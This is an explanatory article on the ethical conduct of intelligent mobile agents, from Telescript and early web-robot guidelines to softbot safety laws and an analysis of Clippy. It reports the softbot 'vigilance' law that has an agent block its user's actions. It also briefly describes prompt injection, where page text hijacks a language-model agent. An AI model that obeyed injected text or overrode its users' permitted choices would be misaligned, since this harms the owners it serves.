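# Ethical and social behaviour of intelligent mobile agents towards users, hosts and other agents

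## What is an intelligent mobile agent, and whom does it deal with?

An intelligent mobile agent is a computer program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf, chooses at least some of its own steps, and can stop on one computer, move to another and carry on there. General Magic, a Californian software company, released the first commercial system for such programs, Telescript, around 1994. Over the next few years computer scientists built dozens of others, expecting that agents would soon shop, search and negotiate for people across the Internet, but that mostly did not happen. A program that runs on a stranger's computer and spends its owner's money still has to deal with parties whose interests differ, so questions about how such a program should behave have outlasted the technology and returned with agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots.

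An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for. A user is any human being who deals with an agent, including the owner and, for example, a shopkeeper who has to answer the agent's enquiry. A host is a computer, website or platform, outside the owner's control, on which the agent runs or acts. Older texts use other names for these parties. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) calls the owner the agent's "authority" and the locations where agents can stay "places". *Mobile Agent Security*, a 1999 report by Jansen and Karygiannis for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "platform" for host.

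Calling an agent "intelligent" implied less in the 1990s than it seems to now. Lange's *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents* defines an agent as a program that reacts to changes around it, controls its own actions, pursues a goal and runs continuously. Learning and mobility are optional. One of White's sample programs waits in an electronic warehouse until a product falls to the price its client has set. Its entire judgement is a loop that checks the price at each announced cut and has the program leave if the price is low enough. Today "intelligent agent" usually means one that uses a large language model to make its decisions. It can take an instruction in everyday English and work out steps that no programmer wrote down. But it is less predictable, because nobody can read a language model the way they can read White's loop and know what the program will do at any price.

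### How a running program moves

A mobile agent moves between computers in the middle of its work, unlike the programs that computers have long sent to one another before running them. In Telescript, an agent moves by executing an instruction called *go* with a "ticket" that gives the destination and the terms of the trip, such as a deadline. The engine, the software that runs agents on each machine, then suspends the program and packages it for transfer.

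*An HTTP-based Infrastructure for Mobile Agents*, by Lingnau, Drobnik and Dömel, includes a complete packed agent from July 1995. The first of its three parts contains the agent's attributes: its owner's email address, an identifier, a home address, an expiry date a week after the start, a log of the two machines it has been on, and an authentication code. The second contains the program, a few lines that print a message, wait, take the next machine's name off a list and move the agent to that machine. The third contains the state, which consists of a waiting time of 60 seconds and the names of two machines still to visit.

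The sending machine posts the parcel to an address on the next host, much as a browser submits a form. The receiving server reads the attributes, compares them with its own policy and with what the agent needs to run, and either rejects the agent or starts a separate process for it. It also reports the new location to the agent's home server, so that the owner can find the agent, look at partial results or recall it. Telescript had stricter checks. Its engines authenticated each other before any transfer, and the destination denied entry unless the sending part of the network could prove whom the agent represented. If the transfer succeeds, the agent's next instruction runs on the new machine; otherwise the *go* instruction returns an error, which the program has to handle on the machine it tried to leave.

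Programs differ in how much of their memory they keep when they move, and Jansen and Karygiannis give an example of each level. A Java applet, a small program that a website sends to a browser, moves as code alone. Aglets, a system from IBM Japan, moves the code and the values of its variables. Sumatra, from the University of Maryland, also moves the running thread, including the exact point the program has reached.

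Suppose an agent has checked ten of 25 shops when it moves. If only its code travelled, it would arrive with no record of the ten. An aglet would still have the list and the best price so far, but it would restart from an entry point, so its programmer would have to write extra code to work out the next step from the variables. Under Sumatra it would continue from the next line. Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, call a move that preserves the point of execution "strong" mobility and the others "weak". The distinction matters a good deal to programmers but makes little difference to the host, which is running a stranger's instructions either way.

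### One agent, three shops

White describes a man called John who has chosen a particular Canon camera and wants to know which nearby shop sells it cheapest. Suppose there are three such shops. John enters the model and the area on his hand-held device, and a shopping application creates an agent that carries these instructions and his authority, which a Telescript agent cannot withhold or falsify. The device can then disconnect.

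The agent travels first to a directory, where it meets the resident agent, obtains the entries for camera retailers and drops those outside the area. It then goes to the first shop, which can see whose agent it is and may refuse to admit it. If the shop admits the agent, it attaches a permit, a piece of data that limits what the agent may do and how much time, memory or computation it may use. The operator of that region of the network also attaches a permit, and the agent already has one from John's side. The agent can do only what all three permits allow. If John's permit allows ten minutes, the region's five and the shop's one, the agent has one minute. The engine blocks an agent that attempts a forbidden instruction and destroys one that exceeds its allowance of time, memory or computation.

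Hosts could also charge for entry. *Info on Telescript*, a 1994 mailing-list post, gives the example of a place that charges 30 "Teleclicks". It adds that without secure permits, agents might clone themselves until the machine crashed, or engage in "other such anti-social behaviour".

In the shop, John's agent meets the seller's agent, gives the make and model, and receives a quote. It then travels to the second shop, whose permit replaces the first shop's, and on to the third. There it is carrying two competitors' quotes on a computer that the third seller controls, so a dishonest host could read or alter them. Finally it goes home and reports. White's warehouse agent shows how a programmer might build in some care for the owner at this stage. It uses at most 90 per cent of its allowance on shopping and keeps the rest for the return, declines any meeting it did not request, and gives its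 report only to its client.

John's agent only compares prices. To buy something, it would need a means of committing his money, such as a private signing key. For purchases, Jansen and Karygiannis suggest using a mobile "window shopping" agent to collect offers and a stationary agent on a trusted machine to complete the sale, so that the owner can tolerate losing the mobile agent.

*Ethical Web Agents* (Eichmann, 1994), which also proposed rules of conduct, sorted such dealings into three kinds. User-agent interaction covers John's instructions and the report he gets back. Agent-agent interaction covers the meetings in the directory and the shops. Agent-server interaction, where "server" means host, covers admission, permits and the use of the shop's computer. Most of the questions about what an agent owes others, and what they owe it, can be sorted the same way. The categories overlap in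 practice, because the seller's resident agent is both another agent and the host's representative. The paper left out dealings between users and servers because it regarded them as the normal business of the Web, involving no agents.

### What researchers expected, and what happened

Sending the program to the data saves messages. In White's example, an owner wants to delete old files on a distant server. With the usual technique, remote procedure calling, the owner's computer requests each operation separately and waits for the reply. Listing the files takes one request and deleting *n* of them takes *n* more. Each request gets a reply, so the total is 2(*n* + 1) messages, or 102 for 50 deletions. An agent crosses the network once and deletes the files there.

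Mobile agents appealed most to people with slow or intermittent connections. In *Itinerant Agents for Mobile Computing*, Chess, Grosof and colleagues at IBM (1995) described agents that roam from server to server until they accomplish their task, and an "Agent Meeting Point" where they deal with one another. In *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet*, Kotz and Gray (1999) thought it likely that nearly all major sites would host mobile code or mobile agents within a few years. They argued that people would want their own ways of filtering and displaying information, that no site could supply every variant, and that portable devices would have connections too weak to download everything and filter it themselves. The filter would therefore have to travel to the site as code, and move from site to site when a task involved several in turn. Kotz and Gray admitted that no single application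 depended on mobile agents, but they saw an advantage in having one framework for many applications.

Harrison, Chess and Kershenbaum, early advocates of mobile agents, made a similar concession in a well-known IBM paper. As Carzaniga and colleagues recall, they accepted that other methods could do anything a mobile agent could do. Huhns and Singh (1997), in *Mobile Agents*, objected to the technique on the same grounds. They argued that a client can send a message specifying the result it wants, instead of a procedure, and let the server decide how to find it. The server then keeps control of its disk and processor and avoids the risks of running foreign code. A modern database will also often search its own data more efficiently than a visiting program could.

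Whether a mobile agent reduces network traffic depends on how much data the alternative would transfer. As a rough example, take an agent of 20 kilobytes that visits 25 shops and collects 5 kilobytes at each. On each of its 26 legs, it carries its code and everything it has collected so far. With *C* for the size of the code, *r* for each result and *N* for the number of shops, the traffic is (*N* + 1)*C* + *rN*(*N* + 1)/2, or 2,145 kilobytes. This is less than the roughly 5,000 kilobytes needed to download a 200-kilobyte catalogue from every shop. But if each shop answers a one-kilobyte query with the same 5 kilobytes, the total is only 150 kilobytes. Carzaniga and colleagues give this accumulation of data as a reason why agents could increase traffic. They make an exception for network management, where an agent looking for the most heavily loaded connection has to carry only one number.

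By 2000 a census listed 72 mobile-agent systems, none of which had found a widespread application. Telescript had a short life, which Lange attributes to its proprietary language and network. The leading conference on mobile agents met for the last time in 2002. In *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, Roth (2004) observed that malware was the only widespread form of mobile agent.

*Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 2004) gives ten reasons why mobile agents failed. They generally perform worse than simpler techniques. They are hard to design, develop and test, since a programmer cannot foresee all the machines and programs they will meet. Hosts struggle to authenticate them because each agent has several identities: its developer, whoever signed the code, whoever dispatched it, and the host it last visited. A malicious host can "brainwash" an agent by rewriting it, and an agent cannot hide secret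 data from the machine that runs it. Every host would have to install the infrastructure, and agents and hosts would need a common vocabulary, but neither condition was met. Lastly, a network that lets programs move between machines on their own also makes it easy for worms to spread.

Vigna writes largely from his own experience, and he also co-wrote the 2007 retrospective, so the two accounts are not independent. But proponents of mobile agents had already accepted much of the criticism. *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) reports a discussion among leading researchers in Zurich in September 2000. The participants saw no "killer application", regarded the malicious host as a largely unsolved problem, and regretted how few quantitative results the field had published. They also pointed out that many applications run inside one organisation, where security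 matters much less. This suggests that security was not the main obstacle, because agents did not flourish inside company networks either, even in network management, where Carzaniga and colleagues saw a potential for huge savings.

The likelier explanation is that hosts had little to gain from admitting foreign programs when a query or a web page did nearly as well. Some even stood to lose. Kotz and Gray themselves asked how a site funded by advertising would earn anything if agents read it instead of people. The mobile code that did succeed mostly travels the other way, as scripts that websites send to visitors' browsers.

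### Agents that act from outside

Most language-model agents work the way Huhns and Singh preferred. The model usually runs on the computers of a vendor, the company that builds or operates the agent. Surrounding software gives the model a web page as text or an image. The model outputs an action, such as a click, some typing or a call to a programming interface, and the software carries it out and returns the result, repeating until the task ends. The website receives only requests, while the agent's code, instructions and memory stay with the vendor or on the owner's machine. Few of these agents move to another host, though some submit a database query or a short script for a host to execute. Huhns and Singh had already remarked that a very complex request language is no different from a very simple programming language.

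Strictly speaking, then, most of them are not mobile agents. Eichmann's were not mobile either. The web spiders of 1994, the subject of the first ethical debate about agents on the Web, stayed on their operators' machines and fetched documents from outside. So his three kinds of dealing carry over easily. If John sends a language-model agent to three camera shops, he still has to trust it to stay within the authority he gave it and report honestly. The shops still bear the load and lose advertising revenue if no human looks at the page. If a shop has an automated sales assistant, the two agents still have to decide how far to believe each other.

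The balance of power between agent and host has changed more. A shop can no longer open up John's agent, read the rival quotes and rewrite the code, but it does control what the agent reads, and a language model may treat text on a page as an order. In prompt injection, someone places instructions where a language-model agent will read them, so that the agent follows them. Vigna's brainwashing is therefore easier to attempt, since it no longer requires running a host and anyone who can post a product review can try it. John's card number need not sit in the shop's memory, but an agent with access to his email and accounts can be tricked into revealing his secrets. The old advice to use separate agents for browsing and signing still applies, and a single assistant that both reads strangers' pages and holds its owner's passwords goes against it.

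Hosts can no longer rely on permits. *Back to the Future*, an essay on agent safety by Spellbound Productions, presents Telescript's permits and authorities as safeguards built into the system, in contrast to the assurances that AI companies give today. The comparison is fair for resources and identity, but the safeguards worked because every host ran the same engine, and no permit could ensure that an agent served its owner well. An agent could stay within its one-minute limit and still bring John the price of the wrong camera. NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's report, which gave official advice at the time, in 2018 because current technology had become much more complex than the environment the report covered.

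To slow down or refuse an agent's requests, a website today must first recognise that they come from an agent. Telescript ruled out anonymity, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser under its owner's login can look just like the owner. A host therefore often cannot apply Eichmann's distinction between agents' dealings with servers and the normal business of human visitors.

A language-model agent also involves the vendor of its model. John's Telescript agent ran on his own device and on the hosts it visited, whereas a language-model agent typically passes everything it reads through the vendor's computers, and the vendor's training shapes what it does. Huhns and Singh asked in 1997 who pays if a malicious server causes someone's agent to buy something on another server. The vendor is now a candidate, along with the owner and the server.

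## What rules of conduct were first proposed for software agents?

The first rules of conduct for agents were advice from people who ran web servers to people who wrote robots. A robot, also known as a spider or crawler, is a program that fetches a web page, then the pages it links to, and so on. The rules were advice because web servers in 1993 tried to answer every request and lacked the control of a Telescript host, which could destroy a visiting program that used too much of its machine.

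Early robots often requested pages too quickly. In *Robots in the Web*, Martijn Koster (1995) describes a robot that crashed the web server he ran at the company Nexor by sending it 170 requests in quick succession. The server had worked without trouble for weeks. When he simulated 20 simultaneous retrievals, the machine became very slow within minutes and would have been of little use to human readers.

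Other robots never finished. Some kept no record of the pages they had seen and kept revisiting them. Even a robot with a perfect record could get stuck in a "black hole", where a script on the server keeps generating pages, each with a new address and a link to another page one level down. Robots also triggered scripts that did more than display a page. GNU's *Introduction to RES*, a chapter in a software manual, gives voting as an example.

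Server owners got little in return. Eichmann called many early spiders information sinks because they often produced only a count of servers or documents.

### Koster's guidelines

In *Important*, a message to an early Web mailing list, Koster assumed that robots would never go away and offered their writers a code of practice instead of campaigning against robots. *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (Koster, 1993) begins by asking whether the world needs another robot, since somebody may already have collected the same data.

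Koster wanted robot authors to be easy to find. The robot should give its name and its author's email address with every request, and the author should announce the robot before running it and stay near the machine while it runs. Authors should suspend their robots when they go away for the weekend, because nobody else could repair any damage. They should also test on their own servers before trying anyone else's.

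Koster wrote that retrieving one document a minute was much better than one a second, and that one every five minutes was better still. A robot should spread its requests over several servers, request only formats it can process, and keep a record of where it has been. It should leave search forms alone, since it might send a query about cars to a database of plants. If someone complains, the robot's author should keep it off that person's site without arguing, and should never try to get round a barrier. Authors should also publish their results, including the raw data, so that other people do not have to run their own robots.

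Following this advice did not have to take much work. Dan, a developer at a company called HaL, told a mailing list that his company had used a spider to compile abstracts of 10,000 web documents. The spider visited no site more than once a minute, and setting this limit took a few hours.

Because of the duty to publish, Koster was suspicious of robots that serve one person. By 1995 he was arguing that nobody should distribute them to ordinary users. His reasons were that there were too many potential users, the author could not correct faults in copies already handed out, and each search burdened the community but benefited one individual. He had persuaded some authors to cancel their releases. He compared such a robot to someone who looks for a book by walking into every shop in the area instead of checking the Yellow Pages first. John's camera-shopping agent would avoid this criticism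 because it starts at a directory.

### Eichmann's two lists

Eichmann was more hopeful about agents, perhaps because he ran a spider himself, one that Koster listed among his better examples. He thought making the Web useful was a more important question than limiting the load. In February 1994 his spider mapped about 36,000 documents. Of those with incoming links, 59 per cent had only one, so people could reach them only by browsing from page to page. A good index might save some of that traffic, but Eichmann left that question open.

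He proposed one set of rules for service agents, which collect information that many people will use, and another for user agents, which work directly for one person.

| Rule | Service agent | User agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Others can readily see what it does and trace it to its operator | Others can readily see what it does and trace it to its user |
| Openness | A community can use its results, and the wider the agent's activities, the larger that community | – |
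| Moderation | Its pace suits the capacity of the server and the network | The same |
| Respect | It keeps to the limits that server operators set | – |
| Authority | Its service is accurate and up to date | – |
| Appropriateness | – | It asks service agents for global information and individual servers for local information |
| Vigilance | – | It does not let its user's requests cause unanticipated consequences |

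The split follows from how Eichmann expected the Web to grow. With millions of users and tens of thousands of servers, it would be wasteful for every user's agent to search everything. Instead, a few service agents would do the broad searching and become servers themselves, and user agents would query them. The rule on appropriateness is meant to bring about this arrangement, which also explains why only service agents have to share their results. *Some General Issues and the Future of Agents*, a survey from the mid-1990s, merged the two lists and told agents in general to share information with others, so John's agent would have to tell other people which camera he wanted.

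Eichmann leaves respect off the user agent's list and does not explain why. He may have pictured a program that, like a browser, makes only a few requests. The omission matters more now because most language-model agents act for one person and would count as user agents.

Eichmann admitted that the rules for service agents conflict. Openness, moderation and respect limit what an agent may do, while authority requires it to do more. Nobody will use an out-of-date index, but a "renegade" agent does as much damage as a good one prevents. At Koster's rate of one page a minute, a robot would need about a week to read a shopping site of 10,000 pages, and Koster thought that even one run every two months was probably too many. An index updated that rarely would contain prices from the previous season. Eichmann wrote that designers must balance these demands, but gave no method for doing so.

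### The softbot laws

Spiders mostly read, so the rules for them mostly concern server load. An agent that can delete files or send mail needs other rules as well. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes such an agent, the University of Washington's Internet Softbot ("software robot"). Its user states a goal, such as sending the budget memos to someone named Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The softbot finds out which Mitchell this is and plans the commands needed to deliver the memos.

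Its planning method was "sound", meaning that any plan it produced would achieve the goal, given certain assumptions. Etzioni and Weld saw that this was also the danger, because soundness does not cover what else the plan does. If the user asks for disk use below 90 per cent, deleting irreplaceable documents is a perfectly sound plan. They proposed four laws:

- Safety: the softbot should refuse to make destructive changes to the world.
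- Tidiness: it should leave the world as close as possible to the way it found it.
- Thrift: it should limit its use of valuable resources.
- Vigilance: it should block human actions that have unintended consequences.

Eichmann took the word "vigilance" from this list but used it for a milder requirement. His user agent has to watch the consequences of what it does on request, for instance when a service charges a fee, whereas the softbot would also have to stop its user from making a mistake. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) lists the ability to question or refuse a request among the qualities people want in an agent.

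### Turning two laws into constraints

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* acknowledged that nobody had yet implemented the laws. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) formalised safety and tidiness. The title refers to the First Law of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which puts protecting humans above obeying them.

To avoid harm, Weld and Etzioni's agent follows constraints, and it accepts any plan that achieves the goal without breaking one. Another way is to give the agent a utility function, which ranks every possible state of the world. This is more expressive but takes more computation, because the agent must look for the best plan and, in the worst case, compare all of them.

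The constraint for safety is *dont-disturb*(*C*), where *C* is a logical sentence that may contain variables. Let *W*₀ describe the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after step *j* of a plan with *n* steps. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step *j* and every way *θ* of replacing the variables with particular things,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *Cθ*.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". In words, any instance of *C* that was true at the start must be true after every step. The agent does not have to make *C* true where it was false. For example, if the constraint is to keep someone's files private and one of them is already public, the agent can leave it public. Weld and Etzioni chose this reading partly because constraints of this form can never contradict one another, since an agent can always satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

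Their example for files is *dont-disturb*(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)), where ∨ means "or". If *f* is on tape or exists as a file, the agent must keep at least one of these true, so it may not delete a file that has no tape backup.

Whenever the planner considers adding a step, it checks the step's effects against each constraint. If it finds a possible violation, it has four options. It can *disavow* the problem if the effect was already true at the start, since the step then changes nothing that matters. It can *confront* a conditional effect by making sure the condition is false when the step runs. For example, copying a file destroys another only if the new name is already in use, so the planner would make sure the name is free. It can *evade* the violation by making another part of the constraint true. Otherwise it must *refuse* the step and look for a different way to reach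 the goal.

Suppose a disk holds 100 megabytes, 93 of them in use, and the owner wants usage below 90. The agent can delete two files of two megabytes each: *old.tex*, which is backed up on tape, and *paper.tex*, which is not. Deleting *old.tex* breaks no constraint and reduces usage to 91 megabytes. For *paper.tex*, disavowal fails because the file existed at the start, and confrontation fails because the delete command removes it unconditionally. The planner can still evade the violation by copying *paper.tex* to tape before deleting it, which reduces usage to 89 megabytes without losing any of the owner's data. Without a tape drive, the planner has to refuse the deletion and, since it has no other way to reach the target, the owner's order too.

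Tidiness is a weaker constraint, *restore*(*C*), which looks only at the final state *W*ₙ. With *G* for the owner's goal, a plan satisfies it if, for every *θ*,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *Cθ* or *G* ⊨ ¬*Cθ*.

An agent may therefore decompress old mail to search it, provided it compresses the files again afterwards. If the owner has asked for one file to stay decompressed, the agent leaves it that way, because the owner's orders rank above tidiness but below safety.

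The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up, dropping any cleanup task it finds no way to do. This can fail because the planner may pick a messy method early on when a clean one is available, and it does not revisit that choice. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

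Weld and Etzioni made no comparable progress with the other two laws, thrift and vigilance. To find the thriftiest plan, an agent may have to examine every possible plan. A vigilant agent that does not know what other people are trying to do might tidy up while they are still working, or spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Weld and Etzioni also suspected that users would find vigilance extremely annoying.

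The formal version makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this, but on a shared computer the second assumption can lead to the harm the constraint is meant to prevent. Suppose a colleague saves a new document after the agent has started. The document was neither a file nor on tape at the start, so the constraint does not protect it, and the planner would disavow the deletion and go ahead with it.

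Later work relaxed some of this. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) used Markov decision processes, which model actions with uncertain results, and added constraints that forbid or require certain behaviour. They proved that their algorithm enforces these constraints and tested it in a real deployment. However, someone still has to think of the constraints. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that a robot may see that it has scratched a wall without knowing that anyone minds, and that designers have trouble foreseeing side effects that do not interfere with the task.

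### Which rules can a machine check?

Moderation and respect are the easiest to check, because a server's log shows who requested what and when. For *The Ethicality of Web Crawlers*, Sun, Councill and Giles (2010) set up test websites, most of which tested one rule of robots.txt, the file that lists pages robots should avoid. One site set a wait of 200 seconds between crawler visits, later raised to five hours. In the logs of four other websites, the share of visits in which crawlers broke or misread the file's rules ranged from 0 to 11 per cent.

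Even here the result depends on what the test measures. Google's crawler ignored the requested delay, but it left more time between visits than the site had asked for. It fails a test in which a single breach makes a crawler unethical, but does very well on one that measures the actual interval. The delay is meant to spare the server, so it would be odd to call the crawler a nuisance on this evidence.

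Identity is harder to check, because the name in a request is weak evidence of who sent it. In one day's log from CiteSeer, a digital library, Sun and colleagues found 46 crawlers that used the name of Google's crawler but came from addresses they could not connect to Google. The rule is also a greater burden on a user than on the operator of a search engine, because an agent that anyone can trace to John reveals to every shop what he is looking for.

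A machine can check in advance that an action satisfies *dont-disturb* if someone has written down the constraint and every effect of every action. Someone can list the effects of a delete command, but a language-model agent has no such list for a button on a website it has never seen. Its programmer can block known commands but cannot prove that a particular click is safe.

The other rules need more judgement. Someone applying them must decide what counts as a "valuable" resource, what size of community is right, and whose expectations determine whether something is "unanticipated". Thelwall and Stuart (2006), in *Web crawling ethics revisited*, concluded that even ordinary crawling requires delicate human judgement in each case, and that these judgements are likely to change over time.

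### What happens when compliance is voluntary

None of these rules was enforced. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, the document that introduced robots.txt, states that nobody enforces it and that robots are not guaranteed to use it. Voluntary compliance was good enough for a while. Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, reported in July of that year that most robots either followed the standard or soon would, and by 1995 he was seeing fewer incidents.

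Conditions favoured these early rules. Eichmann counted only twenty-odd documented spiders in 1994, and their authors read the same mailing lists as the people whose servers the spiders visited. Koster kept a public list of active robots, which put some pressure on their authors. Such pressure works on people who are easy to identify and who care what server owners think of them, but it does not stop a crawler that falsely identifies itself as Google's.

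Commercial incentives also discouraged restraint. Croft (1997), in *Internet Agent Etiquette*, observed that delays, permission checks and accounting tend to make an agent less effective, and that developers often know how much of other people's resources a wasteful design uses but don't have to pay for them. A search company that limited its agents would therefore risk losing to one that did not. Croft wanted to identify the users of agents and charge them for the resources they consumed. Telescript had already offered something similar with its permits and entry fees.

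Much of Koster's advice is still in circulation. *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that writes the Internet's technical standards, says that crawlers should identify themselves, give a contact address, avoid overloading sites, and keep a log so that they do not fetch the same page repeatedly. It does not require them to publish results. Although its headings use the word "MUST", research crawlers may exempt themselves if they give a reason, and the draft has never become a standard. An earlier version, which Illyes and colleagues had submitted under another name, expired in October 2026.

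The draft defines a crawler as a program that retrieves pages "without direct human initiation of individual requests" and schedules the links it finds for later retrieval. It is unclear whether this covers an agent like John's, because he starts the task himself but the agent decides which pages to request.

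## How can one judge whether an agent behaves ethically?

Koster and Eichmann wrote their rules mainly for web spiders, so they are little help in judging a program that gives advice or spends money. Smith, Eloff and colleagues (2003) at the University of South Africa wanted a procedure for judging any agent. In *Agents, security and ethics*, they drew up one set of questions about security and another about ethics, and tried both on Microsoft's Office Assistant, or Clippy, an animated paper clip that offered tips to users of Word and other Office programs. They thought a procedure was necessary because first impressions can mislead. An expert who finds Clippy intrusive, for example, might call it unethical when it is merely irritating. They also hoped that developers would analyse existing agents in this way, improve the next version, and eventually derive norms for new agents.

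Two of the five also wrote a conference version with another colleague. In *A framework for performing security and ethical analyses in agent computing*, Barnard, Cloete and Pretorius applied the same steps to Aglets, IBM's mobile agent system. *Design Issues in Ethical Agent Computing* (2004) then applied the framework to the design of mobile agents.

### Five questions about security

The security questions come from ISO 7498-2, an international standard that names five services a secure system should provide.

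| Service | Question | Answer for Clippy |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Has the agent proved who it is? | No need, because it is part of Office |
| Authorisation | Does it have the appropriate access rights? | Yes, because it mainly opens help files |
| Confidentiality | Can one trust it not to reveal confidential information? | Yes, because help files are not confidential |
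| Integrity | Can one trust it not to corrupt information? | Yes |
| Non-repudiation | Can someone audit its actions? | No need, because it does no harm |

Office 2000 shows why the middle three answers call for caution. It included a component through which Clippy operated other Office functions, and Microsoft had wrongly labelled the component as safe for web pages to use. A malicious website could therefore operate Office on a visitor's computer. A security firm's test program lowered the computer's security setting and copied a file to its disk. Microsoft issued a patch, but users had to install it themselves.

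The answer about auditing does not address whether the program's actions leave a record, which would be most useful after an attacker had taken control. The questions also cover only the case where the agent may be malicious and the host is trustworthy, so they would not reveal the danger that a dishonest shop poses to John's agent.

### The ethical analysis, step by step

For the ethical part, Smith and colleagues adapted a five-step procedure that Rananu, Davies and Rogerson had designed for human decisions. It begins with the facts, the stakeholders and the issue. Clippy appears on the screen, gives tips, and lets people type a question in ordinary language instead of searching the Help menu. The stakeholders are the user, Clippy and the computer that runs Office, but not Microsoft, although it designed Clippy and chose the settings. The issue is whether Clippy may stay on the screen and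 keep moving to offer help that nobody asked for.

Step two applies two formal guidelines. The first is the Golden Rule, to treat others as one would like to be treated. Clippy seems to break it because the animation distracts people, the program monitors their actions and keystrokes, and a paper clip that falls asleep when they stop working can even feel intimidating. But Smith and colleagues conclude that users consent to any breach, because they can turn Clippy off. The second guideline is to consider who benefits and who suffers. Novices benefit from the help, and experts can reduce it or switch it off.

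Step three tests the agent against four ethical theories. Duty-based ethics judges an action by what one owes others. The framework turns it into six questions. Is there a promise to keep (fidelity), a wrong to put right (reparation) or a reason to express thanks (gratitude)? Should the outcome be fair (justice)? Can the action make others better off (beneficence) or protect them from harm (non-injury)? Clippy passes on fidelity because it gives the help it promises, on justice because all Office users can have it, and on beneficence because it may make them better off. The paper marks the other three "not applicable".

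Smith and colleagues attribute this theory to Immanuel Kant, but the questions match the duties of a later philosopher, W. D. Ross. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) lists seven duties, and the framework includes all of them except self-improvement. The mistake matters because the two philosophers disagreed about conflicts between duties. Kant thought lying was always wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross thought each duty only counts for or against an action, so one has to weigh them, and the duty not to harm people weighs more than the duty to do them good. A follower of Ross would have weighed the expert's distraction against the novice's benefit, whereas the paper goes through the list without weighing the duties against each other.

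In rights-based ethics, an agent behaves ethically if it respects people's rights to know, to privacy and to property. Clippy respects the right to know, since users can see when it is active, and the right to property, since it does not interfere with their files on its own initiative. It does not respect privacy, because it is active unless the user turns it off. Smith and colleagues call this a minor threat that the user can counteract, and again find that Clippy is not unethical.

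Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Clippy passes because it affects a single user, who controls it, so its impact is small. The paper does not estimate the benefits and harms, or consider that a small annoyance adds up when millions of people have the same software.

The last of the four theories, just consequentialism, comes from the philosopher James Moor. It holds that good results matter but do not justify unjust means. Clippy fails this test because, although it is meant to help, its default setting compromises the user's privacy, which Smith and colleagues regard as an unjust means. They still call Clippy relatively benign because it is acceptable under most of the theories.

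Step four is relevant law, which they leave out. Step five consists of two informal tests. The TV test is whether the agent would tell the whole agent community what it was doing, and they mark this "not applicable". The Other Person's Shoe test is how the conduct would look from the other side. Clippy would have difficulty passing it because of its intrusive manner and monitoring. They conclude that Clippy may irritate people but does not treat them unethically.

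### Did Clippy really fail on privacy?

Moor (1999), in *Just consequentialism and computing*, proposes a two-stage test for judging whether an action is ethical. First, one restates the action as a general policy, ignoring who in particular gains or loses, and considers whether a rational, impartial person could accept it if everyone knew about it and could do the same. If every such person would reject the policy, it is unjust, whatever its benefits. Second, one compares the consequences of the remaining policies and chooses a good one, though not necessarily the best.

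Moor gives the example of a company that wants to sell discs full of personal information about a country's citizens. Lotus planned such a product in 1990, with the names, addresses, incomes and buying habits of 120 million Americans, but dropped it after a public outcry. Marketers would have benefited enormously, but allowing the sale would mean allowing anyone to put people at similar risk whenever the benefit seemed large enough, and he thinks no impartial person would agree to that.

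Smith and colleagues never restate Clippy's behaviour as a policy, such as "a program may observe what its users do so that it can offer them help, unless they turn it off". It is hard to believe that every impartial person would reject this policy, since few people mind that a spelling checker reads every word as they type it.

The judgement depends largely on what happens to the observations. *Agents, security and ethics* does not mention what Clippy stored, but *The Lumiere Project* (2013), the online edition of an older paper by the Microsoft researchers whose work led to the Assistant, gives some of the facts. The Office 97 version kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only the most recent events, while a research prototype stored a record of which tasks the user had mastered. An impartial person might well accept the product but have doubts about the prototype.

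Microsoft had also changed the default, announcing in April 2001 that Office XP would come with the Assistant turned off. By 2003 the privacy objection therefore applied only to older versions, although many people were no doubt still using them. Clippy would probably have passed Moor's first stage, and the overall verdict would have been the same without having to outvote Moor.

### Could ethical analysis make security simpler?

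Barnard and colleagues argue that security and ethical analyses complement each other. Security measures restrain an agent from outside, while an ethical analysis examines the agent's own behaviour for actions that might harm the community. They suggest that hosts may be able to simplify their security measures if developers use such analyses to build better agents.

This could work where the analysis shows that an agent has a power it does not need. If someone had asked why web pages should be able to use Clippy's component, Microsoft might have blocked their access and so had less to guard.

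But the Clippy case mostly counts against the claim. Clippy got a favourable report on its ethics, but attackers could exploit one of its components to operate Office. A host must protect itself from agents that nobody has analysed and from agents tampered with since their analysis. Vigna's "brainwashing" and prompt injection can both make a well-behaved agent do harm. Smith and colleagues name no security measure that their analysis of Clippy would make unnecessary. Savings are more plausible inside a single organisation, which knows where its agents come from and who can alter them.

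### Objections and replies

When ethical theories disagree about a policy, counting how many support it is a poor way to decide, because the result depends on which theories are included. Two more with strict views on privacy would have produced a tie. Moor's just consequentialism in particular cannot be counted as one vote among four, because a policy must pass its first stage, whatever its benefits. Moor developed the theory partly because he was unhappy that applied ethicists were picking solutions from an "inconsistent pile of principles".

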